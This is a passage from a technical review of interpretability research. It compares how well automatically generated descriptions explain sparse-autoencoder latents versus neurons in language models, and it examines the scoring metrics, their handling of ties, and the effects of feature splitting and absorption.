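Newer evidence comes from *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters recall facts, using prompts such as "The official language of Republic of Ingushetia is". For each unit, GPT-4o mini wrote a description from the three facts, out of a sample of 20, that activated the unit most. It then predicted the unit's activation on six new facts, three that activated the unit strongly and three random ones.

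Latents from the residual stream after the MLP averaged about 0.6, roughly four times the neurons' score. Latents from the MLP scored about as high, so where the latents come from explains little of the gap. Averaging explains part of it, because a single fact can activate 20 or more neurons, many of them weakly, and these lower the neurons' average. When Chen and colleagues scored units one at a time, the most active latents reached about 0.7, while the most active neurons stayed below 0.4.

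The correlation for each unit is noisy because it is based on only six facts. Even a description with no predictive value would produce correlations that vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.45. Averaging over many units removes most of this noise, but the way the researchers chose the units is a bigger concern. They chose latents that responded strongly to the facts, but chose neurons by estimating how much each one contributes to the correct answer. A neuron can contribute to an answer without responding to anything easy to name. The results therefore concern units involved in recalling facts, and a random sample might give a different gap.

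Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't rely on descriptions. They chose five kinds of fact, such as people's employers and countries' official languages, and varied their share in a set of 2,591 facts from 0% to 100%. Latents associated with the five kinds became steadily more active as the share rose. The neurons were already active at 0% and changed little. This suggests that the latents are more selective than the neurons, although the selection method again favors the latents, since the researchers picked them for their activity on such facts.

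Switching off one latent also reduced the probability of the correct answer about three times as much as switching off one neuron. Some of that difference may come from the SAE's reconstruction error, because Chen and colleagues removed a latent by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction minus that latent. They switched off a neuron by setting it to zero, which doesn't introduce this error.

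### Telling activating texts from silent ones

The widest gap between latents and the neurons of large models appears in detection and fuzzing scores. Paulo and colleagues scored each description on 100 texts that activated the unit, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that didn't. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and judged the texts. Because a neuron's activation is rarely exactly zero, the researchers counted a neuron as active only if it was among the 32 or 256 most active neurons at a given token. The table shows median scores; guessing would score 0.5.

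| Model | Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 131K latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16K latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Neurons, top 32 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Neurons, top 256 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 262K latents, residual stream | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 262K latents, MLP output | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons, top 32 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
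| Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons, top 256 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Latents from an SAE with random weights scored 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, so the Llama neurons did no better than random directions. Llama's latents from the MLP output, one matrix multiplication away from the neurons, still scored at least 0.24 higher than the neurons on both measures, so the gap isn't due to where in the model the activations were taken.

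This seems to contradict Ye and colleagues, who also tested Llama 3.1 8B and found that neurons came within 0.01 of latents when only the ten most active neurons at each token counted. The make-up of the two tests may explain much of the difference. Let $a$ be the share of activating texts that the judge accepts and $r$ the share of silent texts that it rejects. Paulo and colleagues used equal numbers of both, while Ye and colleagues used two activating texts and twelve silent ones, so the accuracies are

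$$\text{Paulo: } \frac{a+r}{2}\qquad\qquad \text{Ye: } \frac{2a+12r}{14}$$

If the judge rejects non-activating texts equally well for both types of unit but recognises 30 percentage points fewer of the neuron's activating texts, the neuron scores 0.15 lower in Paulo's test but only 0.04 lower in Ye's. The near-tie in Ye's test could therefore occur even if neuron descriptions miss many activating texts. Paulo's test also gives weak activations the same weight as strong ones. This probably lowers neurons' scores, because Shabalin and Piotrowski found neurons less coherent outside the texts that activate them most strongly.

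### Whether sparsity explains the lead

These comparisons don't show whether the latents' lead comes from how rarely they activate or from the training of the SAE itself. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested the effect of sparsity without an SAE. They trained small five-layer language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. In their main model, each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active at each token keep their values. The rest are set to zero, both during training and afterwards.

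They described 100 random neurons from this model and 100 from each of several ordinary dense models. GPT-4o mini wrote each description from the texts that activated the neuron most, then used the description to judge 20 other texts, ten that activated the neuron and ten that didn't. The sparse model's neurons scored 0.866 (95% interval 0.82 to 0.91), while neurons in a dense model of the same width scored 0.667 (0.61 to 0.72). A dense model that predicted text about as well as the sparse one needed only an eighth as many neurons, and these scored 0.605. The narrowest dense model, with 256 neurons per layer, scored 0.565.

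Greater width helped somewhat, but about two thirds of the rise from 0.565 to 0.866 came with sparsity. Neurons that rarely activate can evidently be easy to recognise from a description, even without an SAE. Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 of the sparse neurons by hand and found that each responded to something specific, such as planning verbs, loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

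Another experiment suggests that ordinary neurons score poorly because each combines many roles, which a short phrase can hardly cover. The researchers trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, which has eight times as many. Roughly 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each dense neuron's make-up. The four largest influences on one dense neuron were unrelated: body parts after the word "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon".

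Silencing the weaker neurons of a finished model helps less. In Paulo's test, keeping the top 32 neurons instead of the top 256 raised the Gemma scores by only 0.02 to 0.03. Cunningham and colleagues tried something similar with their older statistical methods. They limited the number of active directions to the average number of active latents, which closed only a small part of the gap. Ye's result is the exception, but that test gives little weight to missed texts. The most likely explanation is that sparsity helps most when it shapes what each unit learns. In a model trained without a sparsity limit, a neuron's strongest activations can still come from several unrelated uses.

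The evidence has limits. Children's stories have a small vocabulary and concrete subjects, so their concepts are easier to put into words than those of a large model. The test again measures recognition, so it is unknown whether texts written from the descriptions would activate the sparse neurons.

### The case for neurons

Neurons can help explain a model even when their descriptions score poorly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied circuits, the groups of units that together produce a particular behaviour. Its main test concerned Llama 3.1 8B's choice between singular and plural verbs. For example, the model should continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has".

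They measured how many units such a circuit needs, using two scores. For faithfulness, which differs from FADE's score of the same name, they set every unit outside the circuit to its average activation and checked how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. For completeness, they instead set the circuit's own units to their averages, which should make the preference disappear. With an improved method for choosing units, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect results on both measures, and circuits of SAE latents needed to be about as large.

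Earlier work made neurons look worse partly because it used the MLP's output as its baseline, where the second matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from single coordinates of that output needed about 100 times as many units as circuits of neurons. The main comparison by Cunningham and colleagues has a similar weakness because it uses coordinates of the residual stream as its baseline.

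These results show that a few neurons can account for a behaviour, but not that those neurons can be described accurately, because the paper never scores a description. It does use descriptions in a case study where the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, which means getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues traced the answer to 257 neurons, picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Raising or lowering the activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, in ways that matched the descriptions. Adjusting just one neuron, described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions tested.

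The descriptions came from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, published in 2024 by Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab. For each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions. A second model, trained as a simulator, predicted the neuron's activations from each candidate, and the one that gave the most accurate predictions was kept. This shows that more effort can produce useful descriptions of at least some neurons. It is weak evidence that neurons are easier to describe than latents, because a fair comparison would also generate 20 candidates for each latent. The 23 neurons in the case study are also a favourable selection, and the other 234 may have vague or wrong descriptions.

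### Recognition and production can disagree

The studies that favour latents mostly test the recognition of existing texts, while FADE's clarity score and PRISM's AUC test the production of new ones. Recognition tests with random comparison texts mainly penalise narrow descriptions, and production tests mainly penalise broad ones. EleutherAI points out that simulation is lenient towards broad descriptions too, and Paulo and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own test. The conflicting results would therefore make sense if two premises hold:

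1. Descriptions of neurons tend to be too narrow, because a neuron responds to more things than a short phrase covers.
2. Descriptions of latents tend to be too broad, because a latent often responds to only part of the concept that the phrase names.

Suppose a neuron responds equally often to four unrelated things and its description names only one. On a test with equal numbers of activating and silent texts, a judge using that description would accept a quarter of the activating texts and reject nearly all the silent ones. The accuracy would be about 0.63, close to the scores of Paulo's Gemma neurons, even though every text written from the description could activate the neuron. The invented latent for rounds of drinks had the opposite result. Its description, "the word 'round'", did well at detection but produced few activating texts.

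There is good evidence that neuron descriptions are often too narrow. Templeton and colleagues found that neurons typically activated in several unrelated contexts, and the dense neurons in the TinyStories experiment mixed dozens of functions. The evidence that latent descriptions are too broad is weaker. It comes mainly from a group of latents in FADE with good recognition scores but low clarity, and from EleutherAI's writing test, where text written from the descriptions of many GPT-2 latents didn't activate them. EleutherAI didn't run that test on neurons, so it doesn't show that latent descriptions are too broad more often than neuron descriptions.

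FADE is the best available check, because all its scores use the same units and descriptions. Neurons score higher on clarity, and latents score higher on responsiveness and purity, as expected from the argument. The sizes of the latents' leads also fit, since a neuron's unmentioned meanings should lower purity the most, and the lead on purity is twice the lead on responsiveness. But the clarity formula may give higher scores to units that are always at least slightly active, so this pattern could have another cause.

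PRISM's results fit this explanation less well. In its production test, the Llama neurons' lead over the latents disappeared when the descriptions came from Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method, which gives each feature a single description. If latent descriptions were too broad regardless of method, the neurons should have kept their lead.

Recognition tests don't always clearly favour latents either. Cunningham's latents lost nearly all their lead in the last layer, and in a blind inspection, Ye and colleagues found a clear pattern in about as many neurons as latents. The argument also doesn't apply to FADE's faithfulness score, where latents have their largest lead, because changing a unit's activation tests neither recognition nor production.

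A direct test would be to repeat Paulo and colleagues' comparison using texts that don't activate the latent or neuron but contain the same key words as texts that do. If descriptions of latents are too broad, their scores should fall more than the scores of neuron descriptions. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier findings that many descriptions can't distinguish a latent from others with similar directions, which suggests that the latents' scores would fall. We don't know how far the neurons' scores would fall.

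## How the scores treat a unit that is usually silent

FADE's clarity score and PRISM's AUC both depend on how often a text written from the description activates the unit more than an ordinary text does. A neuron's activations nearly always differ between the two texts, but a latent is often silent on both, so many pairs tie at zero. The same formula therefore tests the two types of unit differently, which may account for part of the neurons' lead.

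### What clarity measures for a latent

Suppose that a share $p$ of the written texts and a share $q$ of the ordinary texts activate a latent. When both texts in a pair activate it, let $A$ be the chance that the written one does so more strongly. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, define the standard AUC so that a tie counts as half a win. In a share $p(1-q)$ of all pairs, only the written text activates the latent, so it wins outright. In a share $(1-p)(1-q)$, neither text does, and the pair is a tie. Therefore

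$$\text{AUC}=p(1-q)+\tfrac12(1-p)(1-q)+A\,pq$$

Clarity doubles the AUC and subtracts 1, which gives

$$2\cdot\text{AUC}-1=p-q+(2A-1)\,pq$$

For a sparse latent, $q$ is tiny and the last term is negligible, so clarity is roughly $p-q$, where $p$ is the share of written texts that activate the latent and $q$ is the share of ordinary texts that do. If 40% of the written texts and 0.1% of the ordinary ones activate it, clarity is about 0.40. A written text that almost activates the latent adds no more to clarity than an unrelated text does, whereas a neuron's clarity increases whenever a written text raises its activation a little above the usual level.

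### The same description with and without a threshold

A hypothetical example, with numbers that don't come from any of the studies, shows how much this can matter. Suppose a signal inside the model is normally distributed across ordinary texts, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The mean rises to 1 in texts written from a rough description and to 3 in texts written from a precise one, with the same spread. A neuron passes the signal on unchanged, while a latent passes on only values above 3, which occur in about one ordinary text in 740.

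Clarity is $2\Phi(m/\sqrt2)-1$ for the neuron and about $\Phi(m-3)-\Phi(-3)$ for the latent, where $m$ is the mean on the written texts and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$.

| Mean signal on the written texts | Clarity without a threshold | Clarity with a threshold at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (rough description) | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 3 (precise description) | 0.97 | 0.50 |

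The rough description looks half right for the neuron and useless for the latent, although the description and the signal are the same in both cases. Even the precise description scores only 0.50 for the latent, because half of the written texts fall short of the threshold.

The same calculation can estimate the mean signal behind a given clarity score. In this example, a neuron needs a mean signal of about 1.4 to reach 0.67, the average clarity of FADE's neurons at layer 20, while a latent needs about 3.2 to reach 0.57, the latents' average. Judged by mean signal, the latents' descriptions would be better. Real units vary too much for a single normal distribution to establish this, but a description with a lower clarity score can clearly be the better one.

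A threshold also widens the range of scores. As the mean signal increases from 1 to 5, the latent's clarity rises from 0.02 to 0.98, while the neuron's starts at 0.52 and so can rise less. Puri and colleagues attribute the extra peak of low clarity scores among latents to imprecise descriptions. They may be right about those latents, but equally imprecise descriptions of neurons wouldn't produce such a peak, so its absence doesn't show that neurons are described more precisely.

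### Ties in the published formulas

Unlike the standard AUC, the formula printed in the FADE paper counts only pairs in which the written text activates the unit strictly more, so a tie counts as zero. For a sparse latent, clarity then becomes roughly $|2p-1|$ instead of $p-q$. If a latent never activates, no pairs count, so the formula gives −1 before the absolute value is taken and a perfect score of 1 after. In the example above, the rough description would score 0.95 and the precise one almost exactly 0.

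FADE's published results don't fit this formula. Sentences about belts don't activate the latent for "under someone's belt", so its clarity should have been close to 1, but Puri and colleagues report a low score. The responsiveness scores, which use the same formula, are stronger evidence. In the SAE with 65K latents, some latents respond to line breaks and similar formatting, which data preparation had removed. A latent that is silent on every rated sentence should have scored 1, but Puri and colleagues name these latents as the main cause of a small peak at the low end of the scores.

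The released software therefore probably gives half credit for ties, as the standard AUC does. This is an inference from the results, since the paper's description of the method doesn't mention ties. Running the package on a latent that never activates would show whether it is correct.

PRISM's printed formula also counts ties as zero, but it has no absolute value, so a latent that never activates gets an AUC of 0 instead of 0.5. This could explain an odd result in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, where the Gemma Scope latents have an average AUC of 0.43 across all five descriptions (95% interval 0.39 to 0.46). An AUC below 0.5 would normally mean that texts about the described concept activate these latents less than random texts do. If ties do count as zero, uninformative descriptions would produce the same average when 14% of the latents never activate on any test text and the others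 score 0.5.

Higher scores are also ambiguous if ties get no credit, because a latent's AUC then can't exceed the share of written texts that activate it. The Gemma Scope latents' best-of-five score of 0.54 could mean that their descriptions are hardly better than guessing, or that just over half of the written texts activate the latent and beat nearly every comparison text, which would be a fairly good result. The published averages don't show which is true. The FADE result doesn't help, because nobody has confirmed that PRISM's software follows the printed formula either.

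### What an irrelevant description scores

A description unrelated to a unit should get a clarity of 0. For a neuron, such a description usually scores higher, because some of the written texts will rank high or low by chance, and taking the absolute value means that either result raises the score.

To estimate the effect, take $n$ written texts and a very large number of ordinary ones. If the description is irrelevant, the share of ordinary texts that each written text beats is a random number between 0 and 1, with variance $\tfrac1{12}$. The AUC is the average of $n$ such numbers. Before the absolute value, clarity therefore has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{3n}$, and its expected size is

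$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{3n}}\approx\frac{0.46}{\sqrt n}$$

With 15 irrelevant texts, the noise floor (the expected clarity) is 0.12. FADE probably uses more texts, since each of its 15 requests returns a list. Puri and colleagues estimate that the evaluator writes about 2,000 tokens per unit. Test sentences average 25 tokens, so that is about 80 texts, which gives a noise floor of about 0.05. A latent that activates on one ordinary text in 1,000 has a much lower floor, only 0.002 with 15 texts, because usually none of them activates it.

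Chance alone can't explain the neurons' lead of 0.10. The floor created by taking the absolute value matters only when a description is nearly worthless, because the absolute value doesn't change the score of a neuron that the written texts clearly activate more. If a fifth of the neurons had worthless descriptions, a floor of 0.05 would raise the neurons' average by 0.01.

Systematic differences between written and ordinary texts, such as length, could matter far more, and writing more texts doesn't remove them. FADE represents each text by its strongest activation, and a longer text has more chances to contain a strong one. Suppose a neuron's activations vary randomly from token to token, regardless of the description, and each written text is twice as long as the ordinary text it is compared with. The strongest activation in the pair then falls in the written text two times out of three,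 so the AUC is 0.67 and clarity is 0.33. Clarity would also be 0.33 if the written texts were half as long, because the score uses an absolute value.

A latent that activates at random on one token in 10,000 would gain almost nothing from the same difference in length. It would be active in 0.5% of 50-token texts and 0.25% of 25-token texts, giving it a clarity of about 0.003. Activations in real text aren't independent, so the neuron's gain is probably smaller than 0.33. But Puri and colleagues tell the evaluator to vary the length and style of its texts, and they don't match the ordinary sentences to those texts.

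### PRISM's checks on neurons

Kopf and colleagues ran two checks for such effects on GPT-2 XL neurons. In one, they gave each neuron descriptions that PRISM had written for other neurons. In the other, they replaced the strongly activating excerpts with random ones, shuffled the excerpts and highlights into clusters, and had Gemini describe the clusters as usual.

| Descriptions | Average AUC of the five | Best AUC of the five |
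|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| From random excerpts | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| From other neurons | 0.52 | 0.65 |

The averages for the two random conditions are close to 0.5, so Gemini's texts don't activate GPT-2 XL neurons much more than the comparison texts do on average. This is reassuring for PRISM but less so for FADE, because if a difference in style raised some neurons' activations and lowered others', the effects would cancel in PRISM's average. Both would raise FADE's scores, since FADE takes an absolute value.

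Picking the best of five descriptions that belong to other neurons raises the score by 0.13 through luck alone. The real descriptions gain 0.20 for the GPT-2 XL neurons and 0.19 for the Llama neurons, but only 0.06 for the GPT-2 Small latents and 0.11 for the Gemma Scope latents. The neurons' larger gain may be partly genuine, because PRISM has more chances to describe one meaning well when a neuron has several, but part of it is probably luck, which can hardly help a silent latent. The paper reports neither check for latents, so their scores have no comparable baseline.

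### Averaging over long texts

PRISM adapts its scores from *CoSy* (2024), a framework for testing descriptions of neurons in image models. For language models, Kopf and colleagues apply these scores to a unit's average activation over each text.

Averaging dilutes the activations of a latent that responds to one word. An activation of 10 on one token in a 512-token text gives an average of 0.02. The text still ranks above a comparison text on which the latent is silent, since that text averages zero. But a comparison text with 25 stray activations of 1 averages 0.05, so it ranks above the text with the strong activation. FADE, which takes the maximum, would rank the text with the strong activation higher.

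Long texts are also more likely to contain stray activations. A latent that activates at random on one token in 1,000 activates at least once in 40% of 512-token texts, compared with 2.5% of 25-token sentences.

The written texts may also be shorter than the comparison texts. Gemini is prompted to write ten "sentences with a length of 512 words", and a model is likely to write less than that. Suppose each written text has 50 tokens and each comparison text has 512. A latent that activates at random on one token in 500 will be active in 10% of the written texts and 64% of the comparison texts. Its AUC will be about 0.26 even with half credit for ties, so short texts may be another reason for the 0.43.

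Averaging can help a neuron that responds weakly to a whole topic. If its activations vary independently between tokens with a standard deviation of 1, their average over 512 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.04. A topic that raises every activation by 0.05, too little to notice on any one token, gives an AUC of 0.79. The benefit will be smaller in real text because neighbouring tokens are related.

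### The threshold as part of the latent

It is still reasonable to judge a latent's description by whether it predicts when the latent crosses its threshold. Below the threshold, the latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so knowing when it crosses is a large part of knowing what it does. The "self" latent's low clarity score, for instance, correctly reflects a condition that its description leaves out.

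A latent's description has to produce texts that activate the latent at all, which few ordinary texts do. This is a sound standard for judging a description, but it doesn't justify the comparison with neurons, because FADE doesn't apply it to them. A neuron's description succeeds if the texts written from it activate the neuron even slightly more than ordinary texts do.

The kind of AUC that FADE and PRISM use also detects overly broad descriptions more reliably than overly narrow ones. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring descriptions by altering the labels that mark which inputs express a concept. They deleted half of the labels at random to imitate a description that is too narrow, and added false labels at random until the total roughly doubled to imitate one that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. The AUC fell for nearly all units when the labels were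 too broad, but for only 53% when they were too narrow. A simple difference in mean activation, close to PRISM's MAD, did little better on the narrow labels, falling for 60% of units. Average precision, the basis of FADE's purity score, passed both tests on real units, but Oikarinen and colleagues call it borderline because it failed one theoretical case.

They trace most of the failures to rare units, and the formula $p-q$ shows why. Suppose a latent activates on 0.1% of ordinary texts and has a perfect description, with a clarity of 1. If a new description covers only half of those texts, every text written from it still activates the latent. Clarity falls only to 0.9995, because the ordinary texts now include a few activating texts that the description misses. If the new description instead covers twice as many texts as it should, half of the texts written from it fail to activate the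 latent, and clarity drops to about 0.5. Oikarinen and colleagues tested neurons and linear probes, not SAE latents, but they warn that scores suited to rare units are essential for latents. For tests that use generated texts, they suggest also measuring how many of the unit's activating texts the description covers.

### Controls that would separate the two explanations

The simplest control is to repeat PRISM's shuffling test on neurons and latents, adding FADE's scores, and measure how far each unit's own description outscores those of other units. The texts already exist, so researchers would only have to run them through more units. They could also use texts written for other units as the comparison set, which would remove most differences in length and style. Puri and colleagues chose natural sentences because a model that has to avoid a concept may write unnaturally. Texts written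 for other units also avoid this problem, because the evaluator writes them without being told which concept to avoid.

Another control would set each neuron's activations to zero below a threshold, chosen so that the neuron is active as rarely as a typical latent. Earlier studies silenced all but the most active neurons at each token, but they then used recognition tests. If the neurons' clarity fell below the latents', their original lead would have come from being active all the time. If the neurons kept their lead, that would be good evidence that latents are harder to describe precisely.

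Latents could also be scored on their values before thresholding, because an SAE's encoder computes a number for every latent on every token before it sets the low values to zero. These scores would show how close the written texts came to activating the latent. If texts about belts pushed the "under someone's belt" latent nearly to its threshold, its clarity would rise sharply, which would mean that the description names roughly the right thing but omits a condition. If clarity stayed near zero, the description would be wrong. Values below the threshold need some caution, since they play no part in the reconstruction and may mostly reflect interference from other features.

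## Narrow concepts: feature splitting and absorption

Puri and colleagues attribute many of the low clarity scores to narrow concepts. When a latent responds to only one use of a word but its description names the word in general, most texts written from the description fail to activate it. Two known effects of SAE training could produce such mismatches. In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a wide SAE replace one broad latent from a smaller SAE. In feature absorption, a general latent does not activate on some examples of its concept because a more specific latent activates instead.

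### How one latent becomes several

Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" latent in their SAE with 1 million latents, two in the SAE with 4 million and eleven in the SAE with 34 million. Those in the larger SAEs have directions close to the original but respond to more specific things. Many latents in the larger SAEs never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, so the three SAEs have about 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million latents in use, respectively. In this one case, the number of San Francisco latents grew roughly in proportion to the number in use. Larger SAEs also add concepts that the smaller SAE lacks. For example, the two larger SAEs have a group of latents for earthquakes with no counterpart among nearby latents in the smallest.

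The training loss accounts for splitting. Suppose a model represents the word "make" with a direction $\mathbf{m}$, and adds $\mathbf{a}$ in phrases like "make a cake" or $\mathbf{b}$ in phrases like "make sure". The three directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and the two uses are equally common. The activation vector is then either $\mathbf{m}+\mathbf{a}$ or $\mathbf{m}+\mathbf{b}$, and an SAE could represent it in several ways:

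| Latent directions | Reconstruction error | Activity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{m}+\tfrac12(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b})$ | 0.5 | $1.22\lambda$ |
| $\mathbf{m}+\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{m}+\mathbf{b}$ | 0 | $1.41\lambda$ |
| $\mathbf{m}$, $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ | 0 | $2\lambda$ |

A single latent has to average the two uses, which leaves an error. Adding a second latent removes the error but slightly raises the penalty, so it lowers the loss unless $\lambda$ is above about 2.6. The three-latent solution keeps a general latent for "make", as a person might prefer, but two latents are then active every time the word appears, which raises the penalty without improving the reconstruction. Training therefore favours the two narrow latents, and the SAE ends up with no latent for "make" in general.

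Splitting makes description harder when the narrower concepts have no familiar names, as with particular uses of "make". But in *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE for Gemma-2-2b with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Both are as easy to describe as a single latent for the letter would be.

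### Why a general latent acquires exceptions

Chanin and colleagues also identified and named feature absorption. It occurs when concepts form a hierarchy, so that the specific one never appears without the general one. For example, the general concept "starts with S" is present whenever the word "short" is.

Let $\mathbf{s}$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{w}$ the direction for the word "short", again perpendicular and of length 1. The activation vector is $\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{w}$ on "short" and, ignoring other meanings, $\mathbf{s}$ on any other word that starts with S. If the SAE has one latent for each direction, both are active on "short", and their activations add up to 2.

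The SAE can lower this total by changing both latents. Changing the S latent's encoder weights from $\mathbf{s}$ to $\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{w}$ makes its activation on "short" $(\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{w})\cdot(\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{w})=0$ and leaves its activation on other S words at 1. Changing the "short" latent's decoder direction from $\mathbf{w}$ to $\mathbf{w}+\mathbf{s}$ lets that latent reconstruct the whole vector by itself. The reconstruction is still perfect, but only one latent is active on "short".

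Chanin and colleagues prove that partial changes help too. Let $\delta$ be the extent of absorption, from 0 to 1. The average activity of the two latents is

$$P(\text{short})\,(2-\delta)+P(\text{other S words})$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. Their proof counts activations alone, whereas the loss that Templeton and colleagues used also multiplies each activation by the length of the decoder direction. The penalty on "short" is then $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. This still falls, from 2 to 1.41, so absorption pays under that loss as well.

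Experiments on artificial data agree with the proof. An SAE with four latents recovered four features perfectly when they occurred independently. When a specific feature occurred only together with a general one, the SAE learned the absorbed solution. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, absorption was partial, and the general latent's activation dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 whenever both features were present. Absorption also appeared in an SAE that limits the number of active latents directly instead of penalising activity.

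### The first-letter experiment

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues asked Gemma-2-2b for the first letter of a word, a task where the right answer is always known. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise each letter from the residual stream at the word's token. They then found the latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs that best matched each probe. No SAE's latents recognised first letters as well as the probes did.

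One latent in layer 3 seemed to represent words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines how many S words it catches with how often it is right, was 0.81 out of 1. Yet it did not activate on "short", where a latent for variants of that word activated instead. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the S probe, but the latent activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Switching it off greatly weakened the model's preference for the letter S, but had no significant effect after the researchers removed the S component from its direction. The "short" latent was therefore supplying information about the first letter as well as the word.

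Chanin and colleagues measured how common absorption is by counting the tokens on which the probe correctly identified the letter, the main latents for that letter were all inactive, and one other latent had by far the largest effect on the answer. The absorption rate is this count divided by the number of tokens that the probe classified correctly. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents per token. The paper reports some absorption in every SAE tested, including SAEs for two other models. The true rates are probably higher, because the count excludes cases where the main latents are weakened but still active and cases where absorption is spread across several latents.

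This measure stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2b, by which point the model has moved the spelling information to the token where it will answer. The latents scored with FADE come from layer 20. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025), a set of eight tests for SAEs, uses a version that works at any layer. This version measures how much of the letter's direction comes from latents other than the main ones, so it also counts partial absorption. In Gemma Scope SAEs with 16K to 1 million latents, absorption again got worse with width. The layers tested include layer 19, next to the one used for FADE.

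### What each effect does to a description

After a feature splits, the obvious description of each resulting latent is too broad. Suppose each text about San Francisco activated exactly one of the eleven San Francisco latents, with the texts divided equally among them. If one latent were described as "San Francisco", one in eleven texts written from that description would activate it. Clarity, which for a latent is roughly the share of written texts that activate it, would be about 0.09. The actual figure would be higher because real texts can touch on several aspects of a city.

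FADE's latents 653 (forms of "make") and 821 (expressions that introduce lists) fit this pattern. Puri and colleagues judge both descriptions too broad. An explainer could in principle find the missing condition, since all the activating examples meet it. But the explainer was prompted to focus on the marked tokens, and that instruction may have caused some of the error.

Because of absorption, an accurate description of the S latent would be "words that start with S, except 'short'", plus any other exceptions. Better instructions can't solve this problem, because an explainer that receives only activating texts has no evidence of the exceptions. "Short" will be missing from its 15 or 40 examples, but so will nearly every other word that starts with S.

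Even so, absorption probably lowers clarity much less than splitting does. Karvonen and colleagues illustrate absorption with a latent that misses 5% of the tokens starting with S. If each written text contained one randomly chosen S token, the misses would reduce clarity by about 0.05. The loss would be smaller for longer texts, because FADE takes the strongest activation in each text, so one S word that activates the latent would be enough.

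The problem could be worse if the exceptions include the examples that a writing model is most likely to choose. Templeton and colleagues found that common concepts are the most likely to have their own latents. A concept has about an even chance of having one when it makes up roughly one token in $N$, where $N$ is the number of latents in use. A general latent for cities might therefore activate on smaller places but not on London or Paris, which a model asked to write about cities would often mention. The first-letter experiment doesn't test this conjecture.

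The latent that takes over has an incomplete description too. "The word 'short'" predicts well when the latent activates but omits its role in spelling. Clarity, responsiveness and purity would not reveal the omission, because they only measure when a latent activates. Switching off the latent to remove the word's meaning would also damage the model's ability to spell it.

### Clarity falls as SAEs get wider

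Puri and colleagues tested the effect of width by comparing their 16K latents with 1,000 random latents from a 65K SAE at the same layer. They used their own descriptions and those on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts descriptions and example activations.

| Score | Puri and colleagues, 16K | Puri and colleagues, 65K | Neuronpedia, 16K | Neuronpedia, 65K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
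| Responsiveness | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Purity | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Faithfulness | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Clarity fell the most with both sets of descriptions, by 0.11 and 0.14, more than sampling error can explain. We would expect this if descriptions became too broad, because the other activation scores penalize broad descriptions less. Puri and colleagues hypothesize that the drop comes from finer division of concepts in the larger SAE, since a slightly inaccurate description may still activate a latent in the smaller SAE but miss its narrower counterpart in the larger one.

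They also found that some of the 65K latents had wrong descriptions for a different reason. These latents respond to line breaks and other formatting that was missing from the data. For one new-line latent, the explainer received unrelated sentences and wrote the description "Mathematical expressions and significant numerical values". Neuronpedia's examples showed what the latent responds to, but its description, "function definitions in a programming context", was also wrong. Latents for indentation and for the marker at the start of a text had similar problems.

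The responsiveness scores allow a rough estimate of how much these missing concepts matter. If missing concepts were the only reason responsiveness fell from 0.78 to 0.71, and the affected latents scored zero on both responsiveness and clarity, those latents would make up about 9% of the 65K latents. They would lower clarity by 0.05, roughly half of the observed fall. For Neuronpedia's descriptions, the same calculation gives about 4% of latents and a drop in clarity of 0.02, compared with an observed fall of 0.14. Missing concepts are therefore unlikely to explain all of the fall in clarity.

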